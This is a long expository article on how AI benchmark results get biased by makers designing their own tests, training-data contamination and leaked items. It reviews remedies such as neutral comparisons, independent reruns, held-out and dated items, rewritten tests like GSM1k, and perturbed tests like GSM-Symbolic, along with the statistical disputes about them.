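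Outside testing supports Cursor's claim that its model is good value. Artificial Analysis found that the fast version of Composer 2.5 cost $0.44 per task, while Claude Opus 4.7 at maximum effort cost $4.14.

In July 2026 Cursor and SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5, a larger model they had trained together. Cursor disclosed in a footnote to *Introducing Grok 4.5* that the training data had accidentally included an earlier copy of Cursor's code. This gave the model an advantage on CursorBench, but Cursor did not know how large. It left CursorBench out of the launch results and said it had removed the code from the training data of future models.

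An outside developer could hardly have made this mistake, because it would not have had Cursor's private code. Building a test from private material protects the test from rivals but not from the material's owner. Cursor deserves credit for disclosing the mistake, which outsiders probably could not have done.

Grok 4.5 did not lead even with this help. On CursorBench 3.2, Cursor listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 first with 70.5% and Claude Opus 5 second with 70.0%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 67.2%, and Grok 4.5 scored 66.7%, marked with an asterisk. Opus 5 at a lower effort setting matched Grok's score, but cost $3.91 per task compared with Grok's $1.51. The leaked code raised Grok's score by an unknown amount, however, so the two models may not have been equal.

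Cursor had less reason than most makers to put its own model first. It earns money when customers use rivals' models in its tool, and a leaderboard that always favoured Composer would be of little help to those customers. But the rivals' lead doesn't rule out a maker's advantage, because a skewed test can also raise a model from tenth place to seventh.

CursorBench has changed since then. LLMReference's *CursorBench* (2026) recorded 58 combinations of models and settings on version 4.0 in November, with a top score of 60.4, but described that version as no longer current. It also warned that the test compares models for use in Cursor and doesn't establish a neutral winner.

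A rival also won on OpenAI's GDPval, a test of professional work such as writing reports and preparing spreadsheets. When OpenAI introduced it in September 2025, its own results put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 ahead of GPT-5. In June 2026, Model Intelligence Tracker's *AI Benchmark Update* (2026) listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 first on GDPval-AA, a version that Artificial Analysis runs, with a rating of 1932, well ahead of GPT-5.5. Makers do sometimes publish tests that they lose, but outsiders can't tell how often, because they don't know about any losing tests that a company kept to itself.

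### Neutral comparisons

The most direct remedy is to have people with no stake in the result do the comparing. *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* sets three conditions for a neutral comparison:

1. The comparison itself is the main purpose of the work, which does not introduce a new method.
2. The researchers are reasonably neutral. Someone who published one of the methods six months earlier probably isn't.
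3. They choose the metrics, methods and datasets in a rational way, for example by sampling datasets from the field that the comparison is meant to represent.

Neutral researchers can still make bad choices. They may know some methods better than others. The comparisons in the survey also typically used only five datasets, which is few when results vary so much between datasets. Neutral researchers also have less to gain from the work. Only 12 of the 55 papers were pure comparisons, and Boulesteix and colleagues complain that journals often consider such studies less exciting than new methods.

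Contests can give researchers a reason to enter their methods in a test they didn't choose. In CASP, a long-running contest in predicting the shapes of proteins, the organisers use structures that laboratories have just worked out but not yet published. *Critical assessment in the age of AI* credits the contest with helping to reveal which methods were real improvements, including Google DeepMind's AlphaFold2. Developers still choose their own settings, so nobody has to run an unfamiliar system on their behalf.

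An evaluator of AI models may also be less neutral if it needs a developer's permission to test an unreleased model or sells services to the companies it ranks. Readers should ask who paid for a comparison as well as who carried it out.

### Leaving out the maker's row

When no neutral comparison exists, Omer suggests using the maker's leaderboard but ignoring the maker's own system. Companies put a lot of work into collecting documents and running dozens of programs, and they have less reason to favour one rival over another than to favour their own system.

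Simply Statistics' *The self-assessment trap* (2011) describes a conference on programs that match short pieces of DNA to a longer sequence. Every speaker's table ranked the speaker's own program first and one called Bowtie second. The blog concluded that Bowtie was the best. No single table would have shown this, since each had a different winner, but all the speakers agreed on Bowtie's rank and none of them had a stake in it.

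Removing the maker's row works less well with only one leaderboard. If the maker set up some rivals with less care than others, their order may still be wrong. Suppose two rivals would both score 80% with good settings, but one works well with its default settings and the other loses 10 points without careful adjustment. If the maker runs both with default settings, removing the maker's row still leaves a false 10-point gap between them.

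If a company builds its test around the kinds of page its own system reads well, rivals with a similar design will probably benefit too. A buyer considering the maker's system learns nothing about it from a table that leaves it out. Omer advises looking up that system on rivals' benchmarks. Because those may be biased against it, as Omer notes, a good result there is more convincing than a bad one.

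### Running the test again

An outside rerun checks whether a company has reported its score honestly. Epoch AI did this for GPQA-Diamond with one leading model from each of eight developers. It treated its own score as the true one and calculated

*z* = (reported score − Epoch AI's score) / standard error of Epoch AI's score

A value of *z* beyond ±1.96 would have counted as a significant difference. The last column of the table shows the smallest gap that would have been significant for each model.

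| Model | Reported | Epoch AI | Difference | Gap needed for significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | 6.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | 5.5 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | 5.1 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | 5.3 |
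| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 | 5.3 |

None of the differences came close to statistical significance, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overstatement is rare. Mistral's figure came from another evaluator that the company endorsed. The seven companies that reported their own scores gave figures averaging 1.1 points higher than Epoch AI's. Six of the seven figures were higher, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven one time in eight.

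The check could have missed modest inflation. The companies and Epoch AI used the same questions, so comparing their answers question by question could have detected smaller differences. The results do rule out inflation of 10 points or more in these eight scores, unless Epoch AI's setup had the same error.

The GPQA results don't rule out a maker's advantage in general, because none of the eight developers had made GPQA and so none had shaped it around its model. Rerunning a skewed benchmark with the same items and settings would only reproduce the skewed result. Outsiders also can't rerun a benchmark unless they can get its items. Epoch AI's website, for example, shows CursorBench scores copied from Cursor's leaderboard, and a reader could easily mistake them for independent results.

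### Separating the test from the method

Another approach is to stop people from inventing a method and its test together. In *Living Synthetic Benchmarks*, Bartoš, Pawel and Siepe (2026) propose this for statistics, where researchers often test methods on simulated data so that they know the right answer. The inventor of a method usually also designs the simulation, and can easily choose conditions that suit the method.

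Under their proposal, a field would first collect its existing methods, data recipes and metrics in one shared benchmark and run every method on every recipe. From then on:

1. Anyone with a new method tests it on all the existing recipes and adds the results.
2. Anyone with a new recipe or metric submits it as a separate contribution, and runs the existing methods on it.
3. The benchmark keeps all the results, including cases in which a method fails to produce an answer.

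The inventor of a new method can no longer leave out an inconvenient rival method or condition. Evaluating the new method also takes less work, because the results for older methods are already available. Bartoš and colleagues have built a working example for methods that correct for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results.

The separation isn't complete, since someone could invent a method and later submit a recipe that favours it. Contributors can also manipulate the average score. If every condition has equal weight, adding many similar conditions can shift the ranking, and if every set of conditions has equal weight, adding a redundant set can do the same. Bartoš and colleagues would therefore use the benchmark mainly to rule out poor methods and show which conditions suit each of the others, rather than to name a single winner.

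AI companies could adopt much of this by agreeing before launch on a set of outside benchmarks and reporting all the results. Reusing old results would be harder, because models, harnesses and prices change every few months. For a new problem that has no benchmark yet, like the referral letters between doctors, rivals could design the first test together. Bartoš and colleagues suggest such an "adversarial collaboration" so that no single team can tilt the benchmark from the start.

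### Audit trails

A company that makes its own test can at least publish enough for others to judge the test. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". For a programming benchmark, the audit trail would include how people reviewed the tasks, which tasks they removed, any requirements the tests check that the model isn't told about, what the makers did to prevent leaks, and how uncertain the score is. The company would also report a separate score for any subset of cleaner tasks.

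Ganhotra wants the same rule for tests that companies keep private. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on Expert-SWE (Internal), up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. It gave no scores for other companies' models and did not explain what the tasks were or how it checked them. Outsiders can't tell whether the improvement came from better general programming skill or from work on the particular tasks OpenAI chose to measure.

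Disclosure can help readers identify which results may be biased, but it doesn't remove the bias. Cursor's footnote about Grok 4.5 gave readers reason to distrust one score, though it didn't include enough information to work out how much to lower it. A fuller disclosure might have included Grok's score on tasks that did not involve the leaked code. But publishing every detail could spoil a test by revealing its items. A company could avoid that by giving the items to an outside auditor and publishing only the auditor's findings.

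### The database industry's ban

Database companies had to deal with systems built to win benchmarks long before AI companies did. The Transaction Processing Performance Council, the industry body that sets the rules for many database benchmarks, bans "benchmark specials", which are products or features designed mainly to improve a benchmark result, with no matching use in real work. To identify them, the council considers factors such as whether the company documents and supports the feature, whether customers use it, and whether it exploits simplifications in the test. Independent auditors also check results before companies publish them.

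Some of this would easily apply to AI. The version of Llama 4 that gave Meta its high place on Chatbot Arena would probably have failed such a test, because the public could not use it. Chollet's rule against harnesses made for ARC-AGI-3 is a similar restriction.

The ban would be much harder to apply to an AI model. A database feature is a separate piece of code that an auditor can examine and switch off, but training a model on material that resembles a test changes billions of numbers that the model also uses for other tasks. An auditor could inspect the training data instead, if the developer allowed it, but would still have to decide whether the developer had included a set of practice problems to serve customers or to raise the benchmark score.

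The rule against benchmark specials, which are systems built around a test, also still allows a company to design a test that suits its own product. Cursor's tool, for example, is a real product with many users, so Cursor could follow the rule and still test every model inside that tool.

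## Held-out tests: secret and newly written items

A held-out test uses items that a system's developers did not have while building it, either because someone kept the items secret or because they did not exist yet. The system therefore cannot have memorised the items, and the developers cannot have used them to choose between versions of it. This protection lasts only until the developers get the items, so it depends on who sees them and when.

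### Secret items

An organisation that runs a secret test usually does the following:

1. It writes the items, checks the answers and publishes a few examples so that developers know the format.
2. It runs each system on the remaining items.
3. It marks the outputs itself and publishes only the scores.

Items can leak at the second step. AI companies usually keep their best models on their own servers, so the organisation has to send every question there. The company then has the questions and its model's answers, though not the answer key. Its staff or a later model could work out the correct answers for use in training, and outsiders would probably never know.

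Chollet and colleagues sort the hidden puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 by the risk that they have leaked. They call 120 of them "semi-private" because they have passed through companies' commercial interfaces. Another 120 are fully private and decide the final ranking in a Kaggle contest, where entrants submit their programs. The second set is safer, but it can only be used to rank systems whose owners will hand them over.

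A model's developer may still see the parts of a test that are hidden from the model. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of computer tasks, a model is given instructions but not the program that marks its work. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for signs that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro had learned the marking rules anyway. The instructions for one task called for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach but gave no vocal ranges. When the researchers asked the model to list its instructions, its list included all four ranges that the marking program checks.

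A model that knows music theory might guess those ranges. But better guessing alone is less likely to explain the increase in unstated rules of this kind, which an automatic judge found in the model's ordinary work on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi K3.

### FrontierMath and its sponsor

FrontierMath shows how complicated it can be to control access to a secret test. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems for the benchmark and owns them. OpenAI had the statements and solutions for 250 of them and would receive only the statements for the other 50. Epoch AI may test any company's models on the problems and publish the results. But it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else, so OpenAI's competitors can't study them.

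Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024 without disclosing OpenAI's involvement, because its contract required OpenAI's permission to do so. Shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model, Epoch AI received permission. It then named OpenAI as a partner but did not explain what OpenAI could see. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known that an AI company was paying for them, although the contract allowed Epoch AI to tell them this. Epoch AI later said it should have been more open with them.

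By then OpenAI had reported a record FrontierMath score for o3. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, who believed the score was accurate. But he said Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on the held-out problems, which were still in preparation.

OpenAI also agreed verbally not to train on the problems, according to Epoch AI's reply to the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Under such an agreement, a developer could still use scores on the problems to choose between versions of a model, which can cause adaptive overfitting. Nothing in these accounts shows that OpenAI did this.

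The held-out problems make it possible to check whether OpenAI's access to the other problems gives its models an advantage. In 2026, Epoch AI compared GPT-5.4 Pro's scores on problems to which OpenAI had different levels of access. Tiers 1–3 are the easier part of the benchmark.

| Problems | What OpenAI had | GPT-5.4 Pro's score |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3, 237 problems | Statements and solutions | 52% |
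| Tiers 1–3, 53 problems | Statements only | 42% |
| Tier 4, 28 problems | Statements and solutions | 25% |
| Tier 4, 20 problems | Neither | 55% |

In Tiers 1–3, the model did better on problems whose solutions OpenAI had, and in Tier 4 it did much worse on them. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. An earlier test of GPT-5 Pro also showed no sign of an advantage in Tier 4. GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems at least once, and Epoch AI had kept five of them from OpenAI.

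These results make a very large advantage unlikely, but they can't rule out a moderate one. With only 53 held-out problems in Tiers 1–3, the gap would have needed to be about 15 points to be statistically significant.

Keeping only the solutions secret also protects a test less as models improve. GPT-6 Astra solved all but one of the private Tier 4 problems, and a company with a model that good can produce most of an answer key from the problem statements alone.

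### Items newer than the model

Evaluators can also hold items out by collecting problems with known publication dates and scoring each model only on those published after its training cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. Evaluators don't need to keep these problems secret. But they have to trust the company's stated cutoff, and a "new" problem may be a reworded old one. The problems also stop being new to later models, so evaluators have to keep adding more.

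*LiveCodeBench* (2024) continually adds new programming problems. *LiveBench* (2024) covers several subjects and draws on recent mathematics competitions, research papers and datasets. It checks answers against an objective key and publishes its questions. *Position* (2026) reports that LiveBench replaces about a sixth of its questions every month, so replacing the whole test takes roughly six months. A model that finishes training in the middle of that period may have seen some of the questions still in use.

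Dated items can also reveal contamination. If a model solves 70% of the problems from before its training cutoff and 50% of those from after it, it may have memorised some of the earlier problems, or the later ones may be harder. Comparing models with different cutoffs helps to separate these explanations. A drop in accuracy at each model's own cutoff suggests memorisation, while a drop at the same date for every model suggests that the problems became harder.

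Suppose Model A's training data ends in January and Model B's in June. Both solve 70% of older problems. On problems from March, A solves 55% and B solves 65%. The March problems were new to A only, so

effect of exposure ≈ (A's drop) − (B's drop) = 15 − 5 = 10 points

The other 5 points of A's drop probably come from harder problems. This estimate is right only if harder problems lower both models' scores by the same number of points, which may not be true if one model is weaker.

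In *Puzzling-Bench*, Sharma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested nine recent models on riddles, ciphers and other puzzles from a website where the person who posts a puzzle confirms the right answer. Their main test has 255 puzzles, of which 163 date from 2020 or earlier and 56 from May and June 2026. Six of the models have stated cutoffs before May 2026, and the other three have cutoffs in June.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Puzzles from 2020 or earlier | Puzzles from May–June 2026 | Drop in points |
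|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Before May | 76.7% | 66.7% | 10.0 |
| Kimi K3 | Before May | 63.6% | 53.5% | 10.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Before May | 63.6% | 56.0% | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Before May | 61.3% | 53.6% | 7.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Before May | 54.9% | 36.5% | 18.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Before May | 29.6% | 19.6% | 10.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | June | 66.7% | 60.7% | 6.0 |
| Grok 4.7 | June | 56.5% | 32.0% | 24.5 |
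| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | June | 49.7% | 33.9% | 15.8 |

All nine models did worse on the new puzzles, and at least part of the reason seems to be that the new puzzles were harder. Contamination could also produce a drop, but the drop should then be larger for models that could not have seen the new puzzles. The six models in that group fell by an average of 11 points, compared with 15 for the three that could have seen them.

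This doesn't rule out memorisation. The training data for a model with a June cutoff may contain a puzzle from May once, if at all, but could contain many copies of one from 2015. Each drop also has a standard error of about 8 points. Sharma and colleagues conclude that they can't separate the effect of exposure from that of difficulty, and they plan to repeat the comparison as new puzzles appear.

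It can help to check whether a model finished its reasoning. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) tested a model with a July 2024 cutoff on the AIME mathematics competition. The model solved 58.5% of the problems from 1983 to 2024 and 36.7% of the 30 from 2025. It finished its reasoning on 62.0% of the old problems and 36.7% of the new ones. When it finished, it was right 90.3% of the time on old problems and every time on new ones.

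The paper interprets this as a sign that the new problems were harder, since the quality of finished reasoning had not fallen. But memory could also have helped the model finish the old problems, which makes the evidence less clear. When its reasoning never reached a conclusion, the model still gave the right answer to 6.6% of the old problems, but to none of the 19 new ones. The paper suggests partial memorisation as the reason. However, a model with a 6.6% chance of answering each problem correctly would get all 19 wrong about a quarter of the time.

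### CASP

In CASP, the protein-structure contest, no entrant can look up the answer before the deadline. The organisers give every entrant the amino-acid sequence of a protein whose shape a laboratory has determined but not yet published. Entrants submit predicted shapes, and assessors compare these with the laboratory's result. Only the laboratory and the organisers could leak the answer.

This design needs a steady supply of questions that someone else is about to answer by experiment, and most fields don't have one. Organisers also can't easily check in advance whether new questions are too easy or too hard. *Essential guidelines for computational method benchmarking* (Weber, Saelens and colleagues, 2019) describes this problem in FlowCAP-II, another contest in biology. Several programs got perfect results on two of its datasets and none did well on a third, so those datasets could not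 show which program was best.

FrontierMath Erdős, the set of 68 unsolved problems, applies a similar idea to mathematics. The problems had no known solutions to leak when the set came out, but solutions will enter training data as people and models find them. Epoch AI says it can then leave out the problems solved before a model's cutoff and compare all models on the rest.

### Rewriting an old test

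Researchers can also write new items to match an old public test and see whether scores fall, as Recht and colleagues did with ImageNet. The best-known example for language models concerns GSM8K, the school arithmetic test. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, built a new test called GSM1k at the company Scale AI. They made it as follows:

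1. They estimated the difficulty of each GSM8K problem by counting the steps in its solution.
2. They showed human writers three GSM8K problems of a given difficulty and asked for new ones with the same number of steps. Nobody used a language model.
3. Reviewers checked the problems, and other people solved them without seeing the answers. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 survived these checks and a final audit.
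4. The researchers removed more problems until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K, which left 1,205.

They then checked how well GSM1k matched GSM8K. People shown four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, other people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 GSM1k problems, so GSM1k was no harder and perhaps slightly easier. Two older language models, whose training data predates GSM8K, also did about equally well on both tests, though models that old solve very few such problems.

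The largest drops from GSM8K to GSM1k were about 8 points. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, whatever its size. The Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern more weakly. The leading models of the time, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. For a model that scores about 80%, chance could produce a gap of 3 points between tests of this size, so a consistent pattern across a family is better evidence than a small drop in one model.

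A model whose score dropped could still do more than recite answers. Phi-2 lost 6 points but solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as a Llama 2 model more than 25 times its size.

To test whether memorisation explained the drops, the researchers measured how probable each model found the text of GSM8K:

(1/*c*) Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁)

Here *p* is the probability the model gives each token, given the preceding tokens, and *c* is the number of characters in the problem. A higher value suggests the model has seen the text. Models with higher values tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of 0.36 (p-value 0.03). The paper's abstract gives 0.36 as the square of the correlation, which would make the correlation 0.6.

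Even the higher figure would leave much unexplained. Math-Shepherd, a model trained for mathematics, had one of the largest drops but gave GSM8K's text a fairly low probability. It may have learned from another model that had absorbed GSM8K's solutions. The Llemma models gave the text a high probability, and their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data, yet their scores hardly dropped. A little contamination therefore does not always lead to a large drop, and a model can overfit to a test without memorising its wording.

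The researchers had to send GSM1k to companies' servers to test the companies' models. In case the test leaked, they kept a few finished problems out of it. If a later model did much better on the 1,205 test problems than on the ones they held back, they would have reason to suspect a leak, although with so few problems held back they could detect only a large difference.

*Benchmark Inflation* (2024) rewrote one category of TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. The new version passed four statistical tests of whether anyone could tell it from the original. Some of the 20 models tested still scored up to 16 points higher on the public questions than on the new ones, according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which warns that even carefully matched questions can have a hidden difference in difficulty.

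### Evidence from newer models

*VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026; latest version November 2026) is the closest recent counterpart to GSM1k. It uses programs to produce new versions of old problems instead of having people write problems from scratch. It tests 16 models, mostly from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

Average accuracy on GSM8K rose by 0.35 points with the new versions, which agrees with the GSM1k result that strong models can really do school arithmetic. Average accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 84.5% to 70.3%, and every model did worse. The fall on AIME 2025, which had been public for less time, was about half as large.

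Cheng and colleagues attribute the drops to familiarity with the published problems. But competition setters choose convenient numbers, so a program that replaces those numbers may make a problem harder. The researchers' best evidence against this explanation is that accuracy hardly changed on Beyond-AIME, which is at least as hard but less widely known.

Benchmark makers can avoid much of the matching problem by writing all the items together, publishing some and keeping the rest secret. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a test of how well models use outside software, has 500 public and 500 private tasks. OpenAI's models scored an average of 8.4 points higher on the public half. The gap was 5.2 points for Google's models, 4.8 for Anthropic's and 3.8 for open-source models.

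With halves of this size, chance differences in difficulty could produce a gap of up to 6 points. That would affect all the companies' models, so the differences between companies' gaps are more informative than the gaps themselves. The makers treat the pattern as a reason to investigate and do not call it contamination.

*GIM* (2026) made a similar comparison for 47 combinations of models and settings. The rankings on its public and private items were almost the same, with a correlation of about 0.97, and no model did unusually well on the public items. This is good evidence that the public items had not distorted the ranking, although a correlation would not reveal inflation that all the models shared equally.

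### The costs of holding items out

Outsiders can't look for mistakes in items they can't see. In May 2026, about a year and a half after FrontierMath's launch, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* page, Epoch AI responded in June by correcting 123 problems in Tiers 1–3 and removing 5, in addition to its changes to Tier 4. Only 12 of the 338 remaining problems are public.

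Secrecy was probably not the only cause, since SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks also had a high error rate. But researchers outside OpenAI could have audited those tasks, while nobody outside Epoch AI and OpenAI could freely audit FrontierMath.

Organisers can partly make up for this. Before using ARC-AGI-2's puzzles, Chollet and colleagues made sure that at least two people from the general public had solved each one, which is good evidence that the puzzles are fair. Zhang, Da and colleagues promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open models reached 95%. Publishing by a fixed date lets critics check old results, but later models then need a new test.

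New items are expensive to write and have faults of their own. About a third of the problems written for GSM1k failed its checks. One of the Puzzling-Bench researchers estimated that 5% of its puzzles have more than one valid answer, but the scoring accepts only the one that the puzzle's author chose.

Changing the items also makes scores from different dates hard to compare. LiveBench's questions get harder over time, so a model that scores 66% in July may be better than one that scored 70% in January. Running both models on the July questions would show which is better, if the older model is still available. LiveBench also keeps about five-sixths of its questions from one month to the next, and results on those shared questions can show how much harder the new ones are.

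Finally, a held-out test can still measure the wrong ability. A secret multiple-choice test rewards skill at multiple-choice questions, as a public one does. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one private Tier 4 problem that no model had solved, apparently by finding a 2011 paper that let it skip much of the intended work. Finding the paper is a useful research skill, but the problem's author didn't know about the paper and had meant to test something else.

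FrontierMath Erdős, by contrast, may miss mathematical ability that a model has. It requires a computer-checkable proof, and writing one can take far more work than finding the argument. Epoch AI gives the example of another Erdős problem, on how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart. An OpenAI model settled it with an 18-page proof, but the computer-checkable version took 1.2 million lines of code. A model that found such a proof within the benchmark's budget, but had too little left to write the checkable version, would score zero.

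## Perturbed tests: changing items that should not change the answer

Writing new items takes a lot of work, and researchers then have to show that they are no harder than the old ones. A perturbed test avoids some of this work by altering existing items in ways that should not matter to a system with the ability being tested. *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which researchers make a controlled change to an item's wording, structure, numbers or presentation and check whether the model still solves it. If the success rate falls by more than chance would explain, either something other than the ability was helping the model solve the original items, or the change made them harder.

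### One problem changed in three ways

A test might include this problem: "Maya buys 4 boxes of pencils with 6 pencils in each, then gives 5 pencils to her brother. How many pencils does she have left?" The answer is 4 × 6 − 5 = 19.

| Kind of change | Changed problem | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the answer | Omar buys 4 packs of stickers with 6 stickers in each, then gives 5 to his sister. | 19 |
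| Alters the answer predictably | Maya buys 7 boxes with 8 pencils in each, then gives 9 to her brother. | 7 × 8 − 9 = 47 |
| Makes a small edit that calls for a different answer | Maya buys 4 boxes with 6 pencils in each, then gets 5 from her brother. | 4 × 6 + 5 = 29 |

Rewording a question or reordering multiple-choice options also leaves the correct answer unchanged. Small edits that change the correct answer produce a contrast set, which *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) defines as a sample of items very close to the original, each with its own correct answer. If the question were whether Maya has at least 20 pencils, the edit in the last row would change the answer from no to yes.

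A system that had memorised "19" would solve the problem about Omar and fail the other two. A system that had learned to multiply the first two numbers and subtract the third would also get the right answer with new numbers, but it would still answer 19 when Maya's brother gives her pencils. A test that changes only names and numbers therefore can't detect that the system is using this routine.

### Scoring the variants

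Suppose a test has *n* items with *k* variants of each, and *c*ᵢⱼ is 1 if the system solves variant *j* of item *i* and 0 if it doesn't. Researchers can summarise the results in at least three ways:

- **Mean accuracy** is the share of all variants that the system solves, (1/*nk*) Σᵢ Σⱼ *c*ᵢⱼ.
- **Spread** is how much accuracy differs between versions of the test, where version *j* contains variant *j* of every item. The simplest measure is the best version's accuracy minus the worst's.
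- **The strict score** counts an item only if the system solves every variant of it, (1/*n*) Σᵢ (*c*ᵢ₁ × *c*ᵢ₂ × … × *c*ᵢₖ). For contrast sets, researchers call this contrast consistency.

Three hypothetical systems each take five versions of a 100-item test. System A solves the same 80 items every time. System B fails a different 20 items in each version. System C solves 90 items in the first version and five fewer with each version after that.

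| System | Accuracy on the five versions | Mean | Spread | Strict score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80, 80, 80, 80, 80 | 80% | 0 points | 80% |
| B | 80, 80, 80, 80, 80 | 80% | 0 points | 0% |
| C | 90, 85, 80, 75, 70 | 80% | 20 points | 70% |

Mean accuracy doesn't distinguish these systems, and the spread doesn't show that System B fails at least one variant of every item. The strict score, which counts an item only if the system solves every variant, does show this, but it depends heavily on the number of variants. A system with an independent 95% chance of solving each variant would have a strict score of about 77% with five variants and 8% with 50. Because random slips also lower the strict score, a fair comparison would also give the system each unchanged item as many times as there are variants and calculate the same score.

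### GSM-Symbolic

The best-known perturbed test is *GSM-Symbolic*, by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024). They turned 100 questions from the school arithmetic test GSM8K into templates. Each template has slots for names and numbers, a list of values for each slot, and conditions, such as requiring the answer to be a whole number. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of a 100-question test. They checked ten examples from each template by hand and reviewed any question that fewer than two models solved.

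They tested 25 models. In a separate test, GSM-NoOp, they added a clause that sounded relevant but should not affect the answer. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 22.4% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
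| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Changing only the names made little difference to average scores. Changing the numbers lowered them more, and adding the irrelevant clauses lowered them far more. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 190, but o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

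Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were copying reasoning steps from their training data and could not do genuine logical reasoning. But changing the numbers barely affected GPT-4o or o1-mini, so for those models the argument depends almost entirely on the tests that added irrelevant clauses. Scores also fell when the researchers added relevant clauses, but this is weak evidence for their view because such clauses make a problem harder for anyone.

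### The statistical objections

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested whether each model's 50 new scores differed from its original score, which they treated as exact. But a score of 87% on 100 questions has a standard error of 3.4 points. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, an ICLR blog post, allowed for this error and found a significant difference for only four of the 25 models. Three did worse on the new questions and one did better. Across sets of seven models, one from each family, the evidence for a general decline was borderline.

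Two of those four differences may come from mistakes in Apple's published table. It gives Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned version the same 25.6% on the new questions, although they scored 50% and 33% on the originals. Two versions of Llama3-8b also have the same score, 74.6%. The blog post's test also treated the old and new questions as unrelated samples, so it could miss real drops.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the openly available models with a method that lets each template have its own difficulty. Eight had significant drops when considered one at a time. Gemma-7b was not among them, and Llama3-8b now did worse on the new questions. A drop that isn't significant may still be real, but these results don't support a claim about all language models.

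The new questions also contained larger numbers. In one template, the original problem has 62 toys, but the new versions must have at least 100. The blog post used a separate addition test to estimate that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums in this problem right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original. That 4.5-point difference is most of the 5.9 points the model lost on the whole test, although one template may not be typical. Długosz and colleagues confirmed that the numbers were larger overall. After they accounted for this, four of the eight drops were no longer significant.

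Larger numbers don't explain every drop. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the calculations that Gemma2-9b-it wrote out and found 98.9% correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new questions. If a typical question needs four calculations, the extra errors would lower the model's accuracy by about 2 points, but it fell by 8. The only explanation Długosz and colleagues could find for the drops in Gemma2-9b and Mathstral was patterns learned in training.

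The two sides also disagree about how to interpret the spread in scores across versions of the test. Gemma2-9b's best and worst scores differed by more than 12 points, which Mirzadeh and colleagues considered a sign of fragile reasoning. The blog post argued that chance mistakes would produce at least that much variation on tests of 100 questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues later answered that anyone who truly understands a question should solve it every time, whatever the names in it. The blog post is right that the variation isn't evidence about reasoning specifically, since arithmetic slips could cause it, but a model that slips at random on school arithmetic is still unreliable.

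### Whether the irrelevant clauses were irrelevant

The effect of the irrelevant clauses is much too large to be due to chance, and it was significant for all 25 models. The main objection is that some of the clauses may have been ambiguous. A person who reads that five kiwis were unusually small might reasonably wonder why the question includes that detail.

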